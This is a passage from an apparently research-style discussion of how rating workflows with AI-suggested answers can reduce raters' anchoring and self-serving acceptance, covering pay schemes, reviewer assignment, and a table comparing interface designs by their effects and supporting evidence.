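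Hourly pay without speed targets comes closest to removing the rater's financial reason to accept suggested answers unchecked. Checking then takes effort but doesn't reduce the rater's pay, while the developer pays more for each label. Developers could also offer a bonus for accuracy, though the small one in Beck's experiment had little effect, and a bonus for agreeing with the model would again give raters a financial reason to accept its answers. Even a perfect pay scheme would not stop raters from anchoring on the suggested answer.

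The last option is to keep people away from items they have a personal stake in. For example, a company could stop a project's own staff from approving its model, or avoid asking strong party supporters to label political insults. Choosing reviewers at random would at least prevent a team from picking the most lenient ones. But an outsider may know less about the system, and a reviewer with no stake and little knowledge may rely even more on the suggested answer. Reassigning items also cannot remove a stake that every rater shares, such as earning more per hour by skipping checks.

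### The designs compared

In the table, "carried over" means that the evidence comes from settings other than rating work.

| Design | Effect on excuses | Effect on anchoring | Could it make agreement safer? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources open by default | Probably fewer | Little | Unlikely | Large effect in games; carried over |
| Separate screens for looking and judging | Perhaps fewer | None | Unlikely | Conflicting; carried over |
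| Own verdict first, and final | Fewer | Prevents it | No | Used in rating work; little testing |
| Own verdict first, then revision | May only delay them | Less | Yes | Earlier research on AI advice; no stake |
| Evidence without a verdict | Probably fewer | Less | No | Good for new raters, none for practised ones; no stake |
| Arguments for both verdicts | Uncertain | Perhaps less | Unlikely | One rating study found no benefit; no stake |
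| Suggestion against the rater's interest | Perhaps fewer | Pulls the other way | Yes | Inconsistent; carried over |
| AI decides confident items, people judge the rest unaided | None to use | Prevents it | No | Good accuracy in one rating study |
| Regenerate button or choice of assistant | Probably more | May move it towards the wanted verdict | Perhaps | Moderate; carried over |
| Named verdicts | Uncertain | Little | Yes | Mixed; carried over |
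| Written reasons | Perhaps fewer | Perhaps less | Yes, if only rejections need them | Weak; carried over |
| Audits with known answers | Probably fewer | Less, if raters check more | Yes, if the answers come from a model | Used in rating work; effect on excuses uncertain |
| Equal effort to accept or reject | Little | None | No | Moderate; rating task |
| Pay that doesn't depend on the verdict | Fewer | None | No | Moderate; carried over |
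| No raters with a personal interest | Fewer | None, perhaps more | Unlikely | Weak; carried over |
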